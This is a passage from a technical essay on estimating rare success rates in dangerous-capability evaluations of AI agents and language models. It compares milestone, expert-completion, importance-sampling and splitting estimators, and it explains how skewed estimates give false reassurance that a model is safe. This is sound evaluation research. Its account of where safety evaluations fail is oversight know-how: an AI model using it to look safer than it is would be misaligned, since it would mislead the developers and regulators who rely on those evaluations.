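Skew can't explain such gaps. In "Scavenger hunt", the agent searches a series of folders for text files, each containing a puzzle that leads to the next. With 100 runs at each of five milestones, the *σ* from the previous section is about 0.09, which lowers the median estimate by less than half a percent. But of the 79 runs that ended with the correct answer, only 46 had passed all five milestones in order. Even with a million runs per milestone, the estimate would be near 46%, with an interval far too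 narrow to include 79%. Over all ten tasks, 582 complete runs ended with the correct answer, and 121 of them, about one in five, failed the strict test of passing every milestone in order.

The milestone method's chief advantage, its precision, makes this problem worse. Højmark and colleagues prove that if each milestone is run as many times as the complete task would be, the product of the milestone success rates never has a larger variance than the plain success rate. In a simulation with two milestones, each passed one time in twenty, the variance was 9.5 times lower. But this precision applies only to the probability of succeeding along the prescribed path.

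### An upper quantile that was itself too low

"Agent script", the hardest of the ten tasks, is the closest to what a safety case would need to cover. GPT-3.5-turbo has to modify a simple program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. Three of the 100 complete runs reached the correct answer, but only one of those three passed both milestones in order. The milestone estimate of the success rate was 0.1%, a thirtieth of the 3% measured from complete runs.

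The upper quantile, which a careful evaluator would report instead of the estimate, was very probably too low as well, at only 0.3%. If the true rate were 0.3%, three or more successes in 100 runs would occur about 0.4% of the time. The error would matter if an actor made many attempts. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 26% if the rate is 0.3% per attempt and 95% if it is 3%.

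The strict rate of 1% is much weaker evidence against the quantile, because it comes from one success in 100 runs. If the true rate were 0.3%, 100 runs would still include at least one success about a quarter of the time.

Poor starting states caused part of the shortfall. Only seven of the 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor-quality solutions, and every run at the second milestone continued from one of those seven. When the team started the second milestone from a human-written solution, the overall estimate rose to 4.3%, more than four times the strict rate of 1%. Since about 7% of runs passed the first milestone, these figures imply that the better starting state raised the success rate at the second from 1 or 2% to more than half.

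A human-written starting state can make an agent look stronger than it is. But in the team's early trials, such states biased the results in both directions, so an evaluator can't rely on them to overestimate the agent's ability.

Starting from the agent's own runs has a different weakness, a form of skew. If one passing run in ten leaves the program in a state from which the second milestone is easy, there is a 48% chance that none of the seven runs did so. In that case, the estimate would stay low however many more runs started from those seven states, and only more runs at the first milestone could correct it.

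### Solutions that milestones exclude

The team found several ways in which an agent can complete a task without passing its milestones as planned:

- It does the subtasks in a different order. In a task that Phuong and colleagues used, the agent had to sign up for an online service before installing a web framework, although either could come first. An agent that debugs a large codebase can often start with any of several faults.
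- It skips a subtask, or fails it and carries on. One subtask in the experiment had only 12 possible solutions, so an agent that had failed the earlier milestones could still guess correctly one time in twelve.
- It uses a method that the evaluators didn't foresee. They expected a solution to one maths problem in kilometres per hour, and the model worked in marathons per hour.
- It solves the subtask without showing it. Agents forgot to submit an intermediate answer or used the wrong syntax, and sometimes guessed the output of a long program correctly without running it.

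Some tasks leave little room for this. The three milestones of the Bitcoin wallet task, for example, can hardly be passed in any other order. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses an even more regular task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Every agent gets the same strategy in its prompt, so the experimenters know the correct answer at each step and can measure the success rate on a random sample of steps. The measured error rate hardly changed as they added disks. Unlike these agents, an attacker trying to get into a company's network has no prescribed solution to follow.

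### Why trivial steps lower the expert estimate

The expert's choices gave worse estimates than the milestones. Højmark and colleagues did three runs per task, with 16 completions to choose from at each step. They left failed runs out of the average, which can only raise it, but every estimate was still below the success rate of the complete runs. For "Freon volume", the estimate was 0.2% and the real rate was 91%. The estimates also ranked the tasks incorrectly, with "Agent script", the hardest, getting a higher estimate than "Double then double", the easiest.

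The underestimation comes from the weights. Højmark and colleagues point out that the expert's selections act as a proposal distribution, and that the factor 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) for choosing rank *i* replaces the importance weight. If almost every completion would make progress, the expert's choice changes very little and the weight should be close to 1. But the factor is at most 1/2, so each step at least halves the estimate, even if the model never fails that step.

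"Double then double" consists of such steps. The agent submits the number 1, then repeatedly doubles it and submits the result. Choosing the top completion eight times gives an estimate of 1/2⁸, or 0.4%. This matches the table's estimate for a task that GPT-3.5-turbo completed in 96 of 100 runs.

Højmark and colleagues show that no general formula converts bits of help into success rates, so evaluators cannot use one to correct for this. Suppose an easy task needs few bits and a hard one needs many. Each trivial step added to the easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds at least one bit but hardly changes the success rate. With enough of these steps, the two tasks need the same number of bits, although one is still easy and the other hard, so no formula can give the right probability for both.

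The team proposed a replacement, the Expert Completion Ratio. At each step, the expert counts how many of the sampled completions make progress and continues from the best one. The share that make progress is the success rate for that step, and the evaluator combines the steps as in the milestone method. A trivial step then has a rate near 1 and barely lowers the combined estimate. The estimates were much closer to the outcome rates for some tasks, at 65% for "Collatz sequence" and 98% for "Double then double", but the method gave 24% for "Freon volume", where the outcome rate was 91%, and 0.8% for "Agent script", where it was 3%.

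The ratio depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first, that every completion the expert rejects is a dead end, lowers the estimate, especially for models that are good at correcting their own mistakes. The second, that the best completion is typical of all those that make progress, tends to raise it. The team concluded that plain repetition was the only one of these methods they would trust to estimate or bound success rates on realistic tasks.

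### Agents since 2024

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo are old by 2026 standards, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer agents. Evaluators still use milestones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites Phuong and colleagues and recommends milestones to capture gradual improvement between models.

Using milestones to find where an agent fails is easier to defend than multiplying their success rates into a probability of completing the whole task. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) examines agents on security tasks. In one set of its tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be poor at reusing what it had obtained earlier in a task, but the checkpoints showed that it had mostly failed to reach the state it was supposed to reuse. Its final success rate was therefore weak evidence of how well it could reuse earlier results.

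The nearest recent evidence on routes to success that an estimate leaves out comes from *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents reconstruct images from scientific measurements. It tests an agent's plan and its individual program modules separately, and then the complete solution. Where the plan was sound but the modules failed their tests, 8 of 22 complete solutions passed. Where both were wrong, 3 of 22 passed. The reported percentages imply 17 successes in total, so 11 of them came after the modules had failed. The agents had used error messages and poor results from the full program to correct themselves. Multiplying the separate results would have given those 11 cases a zero chance of success.

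Newer agents that recover from mistakes more often probably also leave the milestone path more often, which would widen the gap that Højmark and colleagues found. But milestone estimates may also be too high. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that long runs fail more often than a constant failure rate per step would predict. One proposed explanation is that agents seldom detect and undo an early error. An evaluator who starts each milestone from a clean state removes those errors.

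Both can happen because success at one step can depend on success at another. Suppose an agent passes each of two steps half the time, so the product of the rates is 1/4. If it always passes both or neither, the real success rate is 1/2, and if it always passes exactly one, the real rate is 0. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses this to show that accurate success rates for single steps need not multiply to the right total. The milestone method avoids this problem in principle because it multiplies the success rates at each milestone *given* success at the earlier ones. But it needs starting states that are typical of runs that passed the earlier milestones, and in "Agent script" neither choice of starting state gave a reliable rate.

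### Rare outputs of small transformers

None of the ten agent tasks had a measured success rate below 1%. Researchers can test estimators on much rarer events only if they can also count those events by brute force, and the events used so far have been far simpler than an agent's task.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, as a test bed. Each model reads a random sequence of tokens and outputs its highest-scoring token. The aim is to estimate how often that output is one particular target token. The inputs come from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python fragments that end in a colon, and jumbled English words.

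Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each combination of model and input distribution to establish the true frequencies. They then selected targets with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, normally 256 per combination. For the rarest targets, the "true" value is based on only about four occurrences. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model calls. That many random inputs have only a 6% chance of producing a 1-in-a-million target even once.

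Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs likely to produce the target. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling raises the probability of tokens that make the target more likely, treating each position separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find helpful combinations of tokens. The other two methods instead fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores in ordinary runs and extrapolate to the rare event.

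The score for an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* is *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference (extrapolation) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition (extrapolation) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
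| Independent Token Gradient (importance sampling) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings (importance sampling) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its scores overstate its accuracy. The methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which the score is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted with the true probabilities. An evaluator who doesn't know the true probabilities cannot make that adjustment. Even with a similar adjustment, the best method's typical error on the four-layer model was a factor of about five, compared with 14 for a constant guess. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, confirm on the same test bed that the two search methods often give estimates of zero for the rarest targets.

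A zero of this kind may result more from the difficulty of the search than from the rarity of the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero, yet the probability is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition has an error that more sampling doesn't remove. It splits the model's activations into two parts, treats them as independent, and recombines parts from different runs to create billions of artificial samples. With a much larger budget, its score improved and then levelled off, still worse than those of the search methods. Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption, which makes the estimate converge to the wrong value, as a wrong weight would.

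### Skew and a narrow proposal in generated text

Højmark and colleagues suggested weighted ensemble sampling, a method from molecular simulation related to splitting, as a better way to estimate rare successes. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies it to generated text, though not to agents. The procedure maintains a fixed number of partial texts, each with a share of the total probability. At intervals, it groups them by some measure of progress towards the rare event, copies texts in sparse groups, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the shares so that each group keeps its total. The combined share of the texts in which the event finally occurs is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, whatever measure of progress is used.

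One experiment estimated how often a small model that writes children's stories would produce a toxic story from a given opening. About a million ordinary samples contained 13 toxic stories, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The experiment also tested a provably unbiased estimator that sorts texts into groups. When the groups were random, about 91% of runs returned zero. The average over all runs was still 2.1 in 100,000, so the few runs that found toxic stories must have averaged about twenty times the rate from ordinary sampling. The estimates were therefore skewed even though the estimator is unbiased. When the groups were based partly on the model's internal activations, only 3 to 9% of runs returned zero.

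A second experiment shows that a proposal covering only part of an event can underestimate the event's probability. Liu and colleagues compared their weighted ensemble procedure with two methods that learn a proposal distribution for toxic stories. Both proposal methods estimated the probability of the original event to within 8%. Liu and colleagues then widened the definition of "toxic" in stages and reused the same samples. For the widest definition, ordinary sampling gave 2.9 in 10,000, while the two proposal methods gave 1.1 and 1.2 in 10,000, about 60% too low. The weighted ensemble estimates stayed within 15% because their texts came from the unaltered model. A proposal tuned to the narrow definition seldom produces stories that only the wider one covers, and if it never produces them, more sampling can't raise the estimate to the true rate.

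## Why false reassurance and false alarm are not equal errors

An evaluator who compares an estimate of *p* with a limit can make two mistakes. False reassurance is concluding that *p* is below the limit when it is above, and false alarm is concluding that *p* may be above the limit when it is below. With a skewed estimator, false reassurance can occur in almost every run on a dangerous model. It also tends to go unnoticed for longer than false alarm and can do far more harm.

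### What a single run can bound

An estimate that is never negative and averages *p* cannot be very high very often. If more than one run in 20 gave an estimate of at least 20 times *p*, those runs alone would push the average above *p*. This is Markov's inequality, which states that for any *k* above 1

Pr(*p̂* ≥ *kp*) ≤ 1/*k*.

A single run therefore gives a lower confidence bound on *p*, because the estimate divided by 20 is at least *p* in at most 5% of runs. In the two-route example, a run with one B success gives an estimate of 91 in a million, so the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is at least 4.5 in a million. More runs tighten the bound quickly. With five independent runs, the evaluator can divide the smallest estimate by only 1.83 and keep the same confidence.

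This lower bound holds even if the proposal excludes a route, because the estimates then average less than *p* and very high ones are even rarer. The bound fails if the estimates average more than *p*, which can happen when a human-written starting state makes a milestone too easy.

There is no matching upper bound, because an unbiased estimator can fall below *p*/*k* in almost every run, however large *k* is. Suppose route B succeeded once in 1,000 attempts without hints and once in 100 million with them. The estimator would still be unbiased, but 99,999 runs in 100,000 would give an estimate of about 1 in a million, a thousand times too low.

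Statisticians have the same difficulty with marginal likelihoods, which measure the probability a model gives the observed data, averaged over the model's unknowns. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) explains that a good lower bound only requires finding places where much of the probability lies, while an upper bound requires showing that there is none elsewhere. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2016) calls the logarithm of a nonnegative unbiased estimate a "stochastic lower bound".

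The 2015 work does obtain upper bounds, but only on simulated data, where the analyst already has one exact sample from the distribution of interest. The equivalent here would be a random success by the unaided model, which is what an evaluator of a very small *p* lacks. (Other upper bounds need assumptions about the spread of the estimates or the routes to success.)

### The same verdict on two different models

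Suppose the limit is 5 in a million, and a model passes if its estimate is below that. The model in the two-route example has a *p* of 10 in a million and should fail. Now consider a safer model that succeeds by route B with probability 1 in a million instead of 9, so that its *p* is 2 in a million and it should pass. Given hints, it succeeds by each route as often as the original model. With 1,000 hinted attempts, the estimates in millionths are:

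| Model | True *p* | No B success (90.5% of runs) | At least one B success (9.5% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | about 1: false reassurance | 91 or more: correct alarm |
| Safer | 2 | about 1: correct pass | 11 or more: false alarm |

The dangerous model wrongly passes in 90.5% of runs, and the safer one wrongly fails in 9.5%. Both models therefore pass 90.5% of the time, so a pass is no evidence of which one was tested.

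Markov's inequality bounds the chance of a false alarm but not the chance of false reassurance. For a model whose *p* is below the limit *L*, the chance of a false alarm is at most *p*/*L*. This bound is 40% for the safer model, whose actual false alarm rate is much lower, and 1% for any model whose *p* is a hundredth of the limit. A model whose *p* is far above the limit can still pass almost every time.

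### Alarms get a second look

An alarm delays the release, so the developer has a strong reason to test again. After a pass, the developer lacks that reason and usually stops looking for other ways the model could succeed.

The value of the second test depends on its size. If the evaluator repeats the original 1,000 attempts after an alarm and accepts the new result, the safer model passes the repeat test 90.5% of the time, which corrects most of its false alarms. But the dangerous model also passes the repeat test 90.5% of the time, so its overall rate of false reassurance rises to 99.1%.

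Suppose the evaluator instead makes 20,000 new attempts after each alarm and judges the model by those alone. The safer model passes this recheck about 99.9% of the time, and the dangerous one passes 13.5% of the time. Over the whole procedure, the safer model's false alarms fall from 9.5% to about 0.01%, while the dangerous model's false reassurance rises slightly, from 90.5% to 91.8%. Rechecking only alarms can therefore nearly eliminate false alarms, but it cannot catch dangerous models that passed the first test.

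Using the 20,000 attempts to follow up on passes instead would reduce false reassurance to about 12% and leave false alarms at just under 10%. It would also require follow-up tests nearly ten times as often, because most runs pass.

Developers don't always resolve alarms by testing. For example, Anthropic applied its CB-1 protections to Claude Opus 5 without settling whether the model crossed that threshold. If such an alarm is false, it may last as long as the protections do. Still, the developer knows that the question is open, whereas after a false reassurance it may first learn of the mistake when someone uses the model to succeed at the dangerous task.

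### What a factor of ten means over many attempts

The harm a wrong estimate can lead to depends on how often people will try. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) calculates risk from the number of hostile actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage from each success. For example, fifty actors who each make 2,000 attempts a year make 100,000 in total.

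If those attempts are independent and *p* is 1 in a million, the typical estimate from the two-route evaluation, the chance of at least one success is 9.5%. At the true *p* of 10 in a million, the chance is 63%. A developer who relied on the typical estimate would think a success unlikely when it was more likely than not.

The gap between the two probabilities is smaller for very small and very large campaigns. Over 1,000 attempts they are 0.1% and 1%, and over ten million attempts both are close to 100%. However, if each success does separate damage, the higher success rate produces ten times the expected damage in a campaign of any size.

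Attempts may also succeed or fail together. Suppose one target in ten has a certain flaw, and attempts on a flawed target succeed once in 10,000 tries. The average *p* over all targets is still 10 in a million, but 100,000 attempts on a single randomly chosen target have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at all, because the target probably lacks the flaw. By contrast, attackers who learn from their failures raise *p* during the campaign, which makes success more likely.

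### Choosing the limit by expected loss

A simple rule for setting the limit compares the expected harm from releasing a model with the cost of withholding it. Let *n* be the number of attempts people will make, *H* the average harm from one completed task, and *C* the cost of withholding the model, including the benefits its users would lose. Releasing it causes an expected harm of *npH*, so release is the better choice if *npH* < *C*, or

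*p* < *L*, where *L* = *C*/(*nH*).

If a completed attack does $1 billion of damage, withholding costs $500 million and *n* is 100,000, then the limit *L* is 5 in a million. If only the first success does any damage, *L* rises to 6.9 in a million.

Under this rule, the two errors can have very unequal costs. A false alarm means withholding a model whose *p* is below the limit. It costs *C* minus the harm the model would have done, so it can never cost more than *C*. False reassurance means releasing a model whose *p* is above the limit, and its cost, *npH* − *C*, keeps growing with *p*. With the figures above, a false alarm costs at most $500 million, while false reassurance about a model with a *p* of 100 in a million costs $9.5 billion. This does not justify withholding every model, because a larger *C* also raises the limit.

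An evaluator doesn't know *p*, so the rule has to use the average of *p* over the values that remain plausible after the test. Suppose the evaluator knows that the model is one of the two in the table and considers them equally likely. A pass leaves the odds unchanged, so the average *p* is still 6 in a million, and the evaluator should withhold the model even though the estimate was 1 in a million. The evaluator could justify release only with other grounds for putting the probability that the model is the dangerous one below 37.5%.

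Many people would refuse to weigh deaths against lost revenue. A regulator can instead set a limit on the chance of catastrophe directly, and we can use the formula to work out the trade-off that limit implies. Suppose a regulator adopts the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues give as an example, and counts one completed task as a catastrophe. Over 100,000 attempts, the success rate per attempt, *p*, must then be below about 1 in 100 million. This is equivalent to setting the cost of withholding the model at a thousandth of the harm from one success.

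### Scoring estimators when the errors have different costs

Researchers who compare estimation methods face the same choice, because any score has to weigh low estimates against high ones. Parulekar and Liu make the weighting adjustable. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, their loss is

*p*^(*α* − 2) × ∫ (*t* − *p*) / (*t* + *ε*)^*α* d*t*, integrated from *p* to *q*.

The integral adds up the error between the truth and the estimate, and *α* controls how much more the error counts near zero. The factor in front makes an error of a given ratio count about equally whether *p* is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The small constant *ε* keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With *ε* = 0 and *α* = 2, the formula gives the score that Wu and Hilton used.

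At *α* = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs the same as one ten times too high. Higher settings penalise underestimates more. Ignoring *ε*, the losses are:

| *α* | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Ratio | Parulekar and Liu's suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1 | comparing methods |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 | 4.8 | product safety oversight |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 | 100 | catastrophic-risk audit, lowest setting |
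| 6 | 0.05 | 17,500 | 350,000 | catastrophic-risk audit, highest setting |

The range of 3 to 6 suggested for catastrophic risks thus covers very different judgements about the relative cost of the two errors.

The setting can also change what an uncertain evaluator should report. With the factor *p*^(*α* − 2), an evaluator who considers 2 and 10 in a million equally likely minimises the expected loss by reporting 4.5 in a million at *α* = 1.5, 6 at *α* = 2 and 8.7 at *α* = 3. Only the report at *α* = 2 is the average of the plausible values of *p*, which the expected-loss rule requires. Without the factor, the average would be the best report whatever *α* was.

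Parulekar and Liu applied the loss to Wu and Hilton's small transformers. They compared the existing methods with a new one, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, which applies splitting to a model's internal activations. It fits a distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs, then moves 2,000 simulated activations through a series of levels, each closer to producing the target token. The average losses were:

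| Method | *α* = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | *α* = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 857 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

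When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, activation splitting does best on two models and roughly ties on the third. When underestimates are penalized more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition does best on all three because it tends to overestimate. The two importance-sampling methods, which did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, come last here because their many zero estimates are no longer adjusted before scoring.

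The advantage of activation splitting at *α* = 1.5 is partly uncertain because the "true" values for the rarest tokens are rough. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable values, the method no longer consistently performed best, especially on the two-layer model. The reversal does not depend on the new loss, since it also appears under two older measures, one that penalises overestimation and underestimation equally and one that penalises underestimation more.

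A tendency to overestimate does not guarantee a cautious result either. On hexadecimal strings in the two-layer model, Quadratic Logit Decomposition had an average loss of 14,600 at *α* = 2. Some of its estimates must have been far too low, because even an estimate of 1 for a one-in-a-billion event gives a loss of only about 20 at that setting.

Activation splitting also produced some severe underestimates that repeated runs would not have revealed. When Parulekar and Liu ran it five times per token, the results agreed closely, but their average could still be wrong by orders of magnitude. They traced the worst cases mainly to the fitted distribution. In a test on 12 difficult tokens, estimates were at least a thousand times too low for 92% of the tokens with a normal distribution, and for 8% with the heavier-tailed distribution they normally used.

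Parulekar and Liu conclude that people auditing catastrophic risk may prefer a method that overestimates, while users for whom false alarms cause serious problems may prefer one with less bias. They do not treat their method's estimates as certified bounds.

### Where to put the caution

The suggestion that an audit might prefer a biased method resembles one side of an older dispute about chemicals that may cause cancer. In the 1980s, US agencies built caution into their risk estimates by choosing the assumption that gave the higher risk at each step. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) argued that scientists should report the expected risk, averaged over the possibilities, and leave officials to decide how much to spend on reducing it. According to the Cato Institute, the US government's 1990 Regulatory Program similarly held that choosing a safety margin is a value judgement,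 which analysts should not conceal inside a scientific estimate.

One reason is that small overestimates multiply. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if a risk is the product of five independent factors and analysts double each one, the result is 32 times too high. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (1994) analyzes log-normal factors. With five such factors, each with a *σ* of 1, multiplying their 95% quantiles gives about 94 times the 95% quantile of the product.

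The same thing happens with milestones. In the "Implement paper" task, each of the four milestones has a 97.5% credible bound of 28%, and multiplying these bounds gives about 1 in 150. That is about 18 times higher than the bound Phuong and colleagues calculated for the whole task from the same failures and priors. Nobody chose this margin, which is a side effect of multiplying the bounds. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each factor a range and simulating the combined result.

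Unequal margins can also lead people to focus safeguards on the smaller risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, A and B, where A is twice as risky as B. If analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B appears more dangerous, and regulators concentrate on it. An AI developer could make the same mistake by using a padded estimate for cyberattacks and an unpadded one for biological weapons.

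False alarms do further harm if people stop believing them. Nichols and Zeckhauser expect that officials who know estimates are inflated will start to discount them. In the two-route example, both kinds of model set off alarms at the same rate, so if only one model in twenty is dangerous, nineteen alarms in twenty are false. A developer who has investigated a dozen false alarms may treat the next alarm as routine.

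Finkel, in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, adapted from a 1989 paper, defends some of the caution. He argues that choosing a best estimate also requires a value judgement about how to balance overestimating a risk against underestimating it. Cautious assumptions may also make up for dangers the analysis omits. For example, regulators at the time ignored much of the variation in people's susceptibility to cancer.

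Finkel also argues that when a quantity is skewed, a figure that looks exaggerated may be close to the average. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, radon, a radioactive gas, averaged about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about a fifth of the homes exceeded that level. A regulator who used the typical home to estimate total exposure would greatly underestimate it.

The two sides disagree less about what analysts should disclose. Nichols and Zeckhauser want them to report a range of estimates with the probability of each, as well as the average. Finkel wants them to describe the uncertainty fully, so that officials can openly choose how cautious to be. US policy has since moved further against built-in caution. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, a 2025 executive order lets federal agencies use "overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires them. PolicyRisk's *President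 Orders Science Back to the Gold Standard Era* describes a broader exception that also covers assumptions "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action".

There is a good case for separating the estimate from the decision in a rare-event evaluation, but it depends on what counts as the best estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser mean an average over everything that might be true, including the possibility that the analysis is wrong. A single run doesn't produce that average. In the example with two equally likely models, the run usually gives 1 in a million, while the average is 6 in a million. A developer who reports 1 in a million as a neutral best estimate and promises to be cautious later has already left out most of the risk.

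Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor does not fix this. With a limit of 5 in a million, a factor of four leaves every verdict in the table unchanged, and the dangerous model still passes in 90.5% of runs. A factor of six makes both models fail every time. No factor passes the safer model and fails the dangerous one, because the evaluator gets the same estimate for both in nine runs out of ten.

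## Upper bounds from repeated runs

No safety factor can separate the dangerous model from the safer one, so an evaluator might instead repeat the run and pool the results. With a good pooling rule, this improves the estimate, but an upper bound on *p* also requires an assumption about successes the evaluator has not seen.

### What agreement among runs is worth

In the two-route example, a run of 1,000 hinted attempts misses route B 90.5% of the time. Ten independent runs all miss it 37% of the time, and thirty all miss it 5% of the time. When ten runs all miss route B, their estimates are all close to 1 in a million, a tenth of the true value, and the highest is typically only about 10% above the lowest.

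Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a test result by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the risk is elevated, divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. We can apply this to the ten low runs by comparing the example model with one that has no route B and therefore a *p* of only 1 in a million. The ten low runs have a probability of 0.37 for the first model and 1 for the second, so they shift the odds towards the second by a factor of 2.7. Thirty low runs would shift them by a factor of 20. But if the hinted model succeeded by route B only once in 100 million attempts, thirty low runs would shift the odds by just 0.03%.

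Repeating runs does not help with some comparisons. The safer model of the previous section gives low estimates as often as the dangerous one, so any number of them leaves the odds between the two unchanged. Kaur illustrates the general point with a red-teaming procedure that draws harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models. A single failure to find harm shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine if the procedure also draws harmful behaviour from only 10% of safe models, but it is no evidence of safety if that figure is 90%.

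Disagreement between runs is much more informative than agreement. If nine runs give an estimate of 1 in a million and one gives 91 in a million, the evaluator has learned that a rare kind of success accounts for most of the probability of success. The high run is the best evidence in the set, even though it may look like an outlier.

### Pooling the runs

The mean of several unbiased estimates is also unbiased. When the runs are equally long, it equals the estimate from one long run. With ten runs of 1,000 attempts, the mean is about 1 in a million in 37% of evaluations, 10 in a million in another 37%, and 19 in a million or more in the remaining 26%.

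Other common ways of combining runs reduce the influence of the high ones, and so make the underestimate permanent:

| Pooling rule | Result with very many runs (millionths) | Share of ten-run evaluations giving less than 5 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 37% |
| Mean after dropping the highest tenth of the runs | 1 | 75% |
| Mean of the logarithms, converted back | 1.5 | 99% |
| Median | 1 | 99.9% |
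| Mean weighted by each run's apparent precision | 1 | almost 100% |

Researchers often use the last rule to combine medical trials, weighting each trial by the inverse square of its standard error. It is the worst choice here. The calculated standard error is about 0.03 in a million for a low run and about 90 in a million for a high run, which has one B success, so the high run counts for about an eight-millionth as much as a low one.

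If the estimates were log-normal, an evaluator could correct the mean of the logarithms by adding half their variance before converting back. In the two-route example, the corrected result settles at 3.8 in a million, which is still too low because the estimates are not log-normal. When every run gives a low estimate, the logarithms hardly vary, so the correction adds almost nothing.

An evaluator who repeats a milestone test can combine the results in two ways. For the task with four milestones, each passed one time in ten, suppose the evaluator repeats the whole test five times, with ten runs per milestone in each test. They can multiply the success rates within each test and average the five products, or combine the fifty runs at each milestone and then multiply the four combined rates. Both estimates are unbiased, but the average of the products is zero in 37% of evaluations, while the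 product of the combined rates is zero in only 2%. Combining the runs first also reduces the standard error from 155% of *p* to 97%.

### Quantiles, bootstrap intervals and credible bounds

A high percentile of the estimates can be far too low or far too high, even though it looks more cautious than their mean. In the two-route example, the 90th percentile of single-run estimates is about 1 in a million, ten times too low, and the 95th is about 91 in a million, nine times too high. The jump comes at the 90.5th percentile because 90.5% of runs have no success by route B. That share depends on the length of the runs. With 1,100 attempts per run, only 89.6% of runs have no success by route B, so the 90th percentile rises from 1 to 83 in a million although the model is the same.

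These figures describe an unlimited number of runs, and an evaluator has to estimate them from a few. The 95th percentile of twenty estimates is the second-highest one, which in 42% of evaluations is again about 1 in a million. (In "Agent script", the hardest of the agent tasks described earlier, a 97.5% quantile was very probably too low as well.)

To turn the highest of several estimates into a confidence bound, the evaluator must know how often a single run reaches the true value. If each run has at least probability *s* of reaching it, the probability that all *m* runs fall short is at most (1 − *s*)^*m*. For an estimator whose median equals its mean, *s* is one half, so five runs are enough for 95% confidence. In the two-route example, *s* is 9.5% and the evaluator needs 30 runs. A log-normal estimator with *σ* = 3 requires 44. The evaluator can't determine *s* from a set of low runs,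 and *s* shrinks as the skew grows.

A *bootstrap interval* has a similar weakness. A computer draws new samples with replacement from the recorded attempts, recalculates the estimate for each sample, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If the run has no B success, neither does any new sample, and the interval is about 0.94 to 1.06 in a million. With 1,000 hinted attempts, the "95%" interval contains the true *p* in only 9.5% of evaluations.

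Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, explain why no fixed number of observations guarantees that a bootstrap interval will contain the true mean. Their argument applies to a quantity that is 1 with a tiny probability and otherwise 0. For any sample size, that probability can be so small that almost every sample contains only zeros. The bootstrap interval for such a sample contains only zero, so it misses the true mean. Intervals based on the normal distribution fail in the same way.

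A *credible bound* can allow for successes the evaluator has not seen, but only to the extent that the prior does. Suppose the evaluator initially considers the model equally likely to be the one in the example or one without route B. After ten low runs, the probability that it is the one in the example is still 27%, so the 95% credible bound is 10 in a million. After thirty, that probability is 4.7%, so the bound drops to 1 in a million. A prior that also included routes rarer than B under the hints would have kept the bound higher.

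A *confidence bound* must be wrong no more often than its stated error rate, whatever the value of *p*. Statisticians have an exact bound for plain repeated runs.

### The exact bound for plain repetition

After *n* failures in *n* independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation, known as the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur credits this method for handling records with no successes to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

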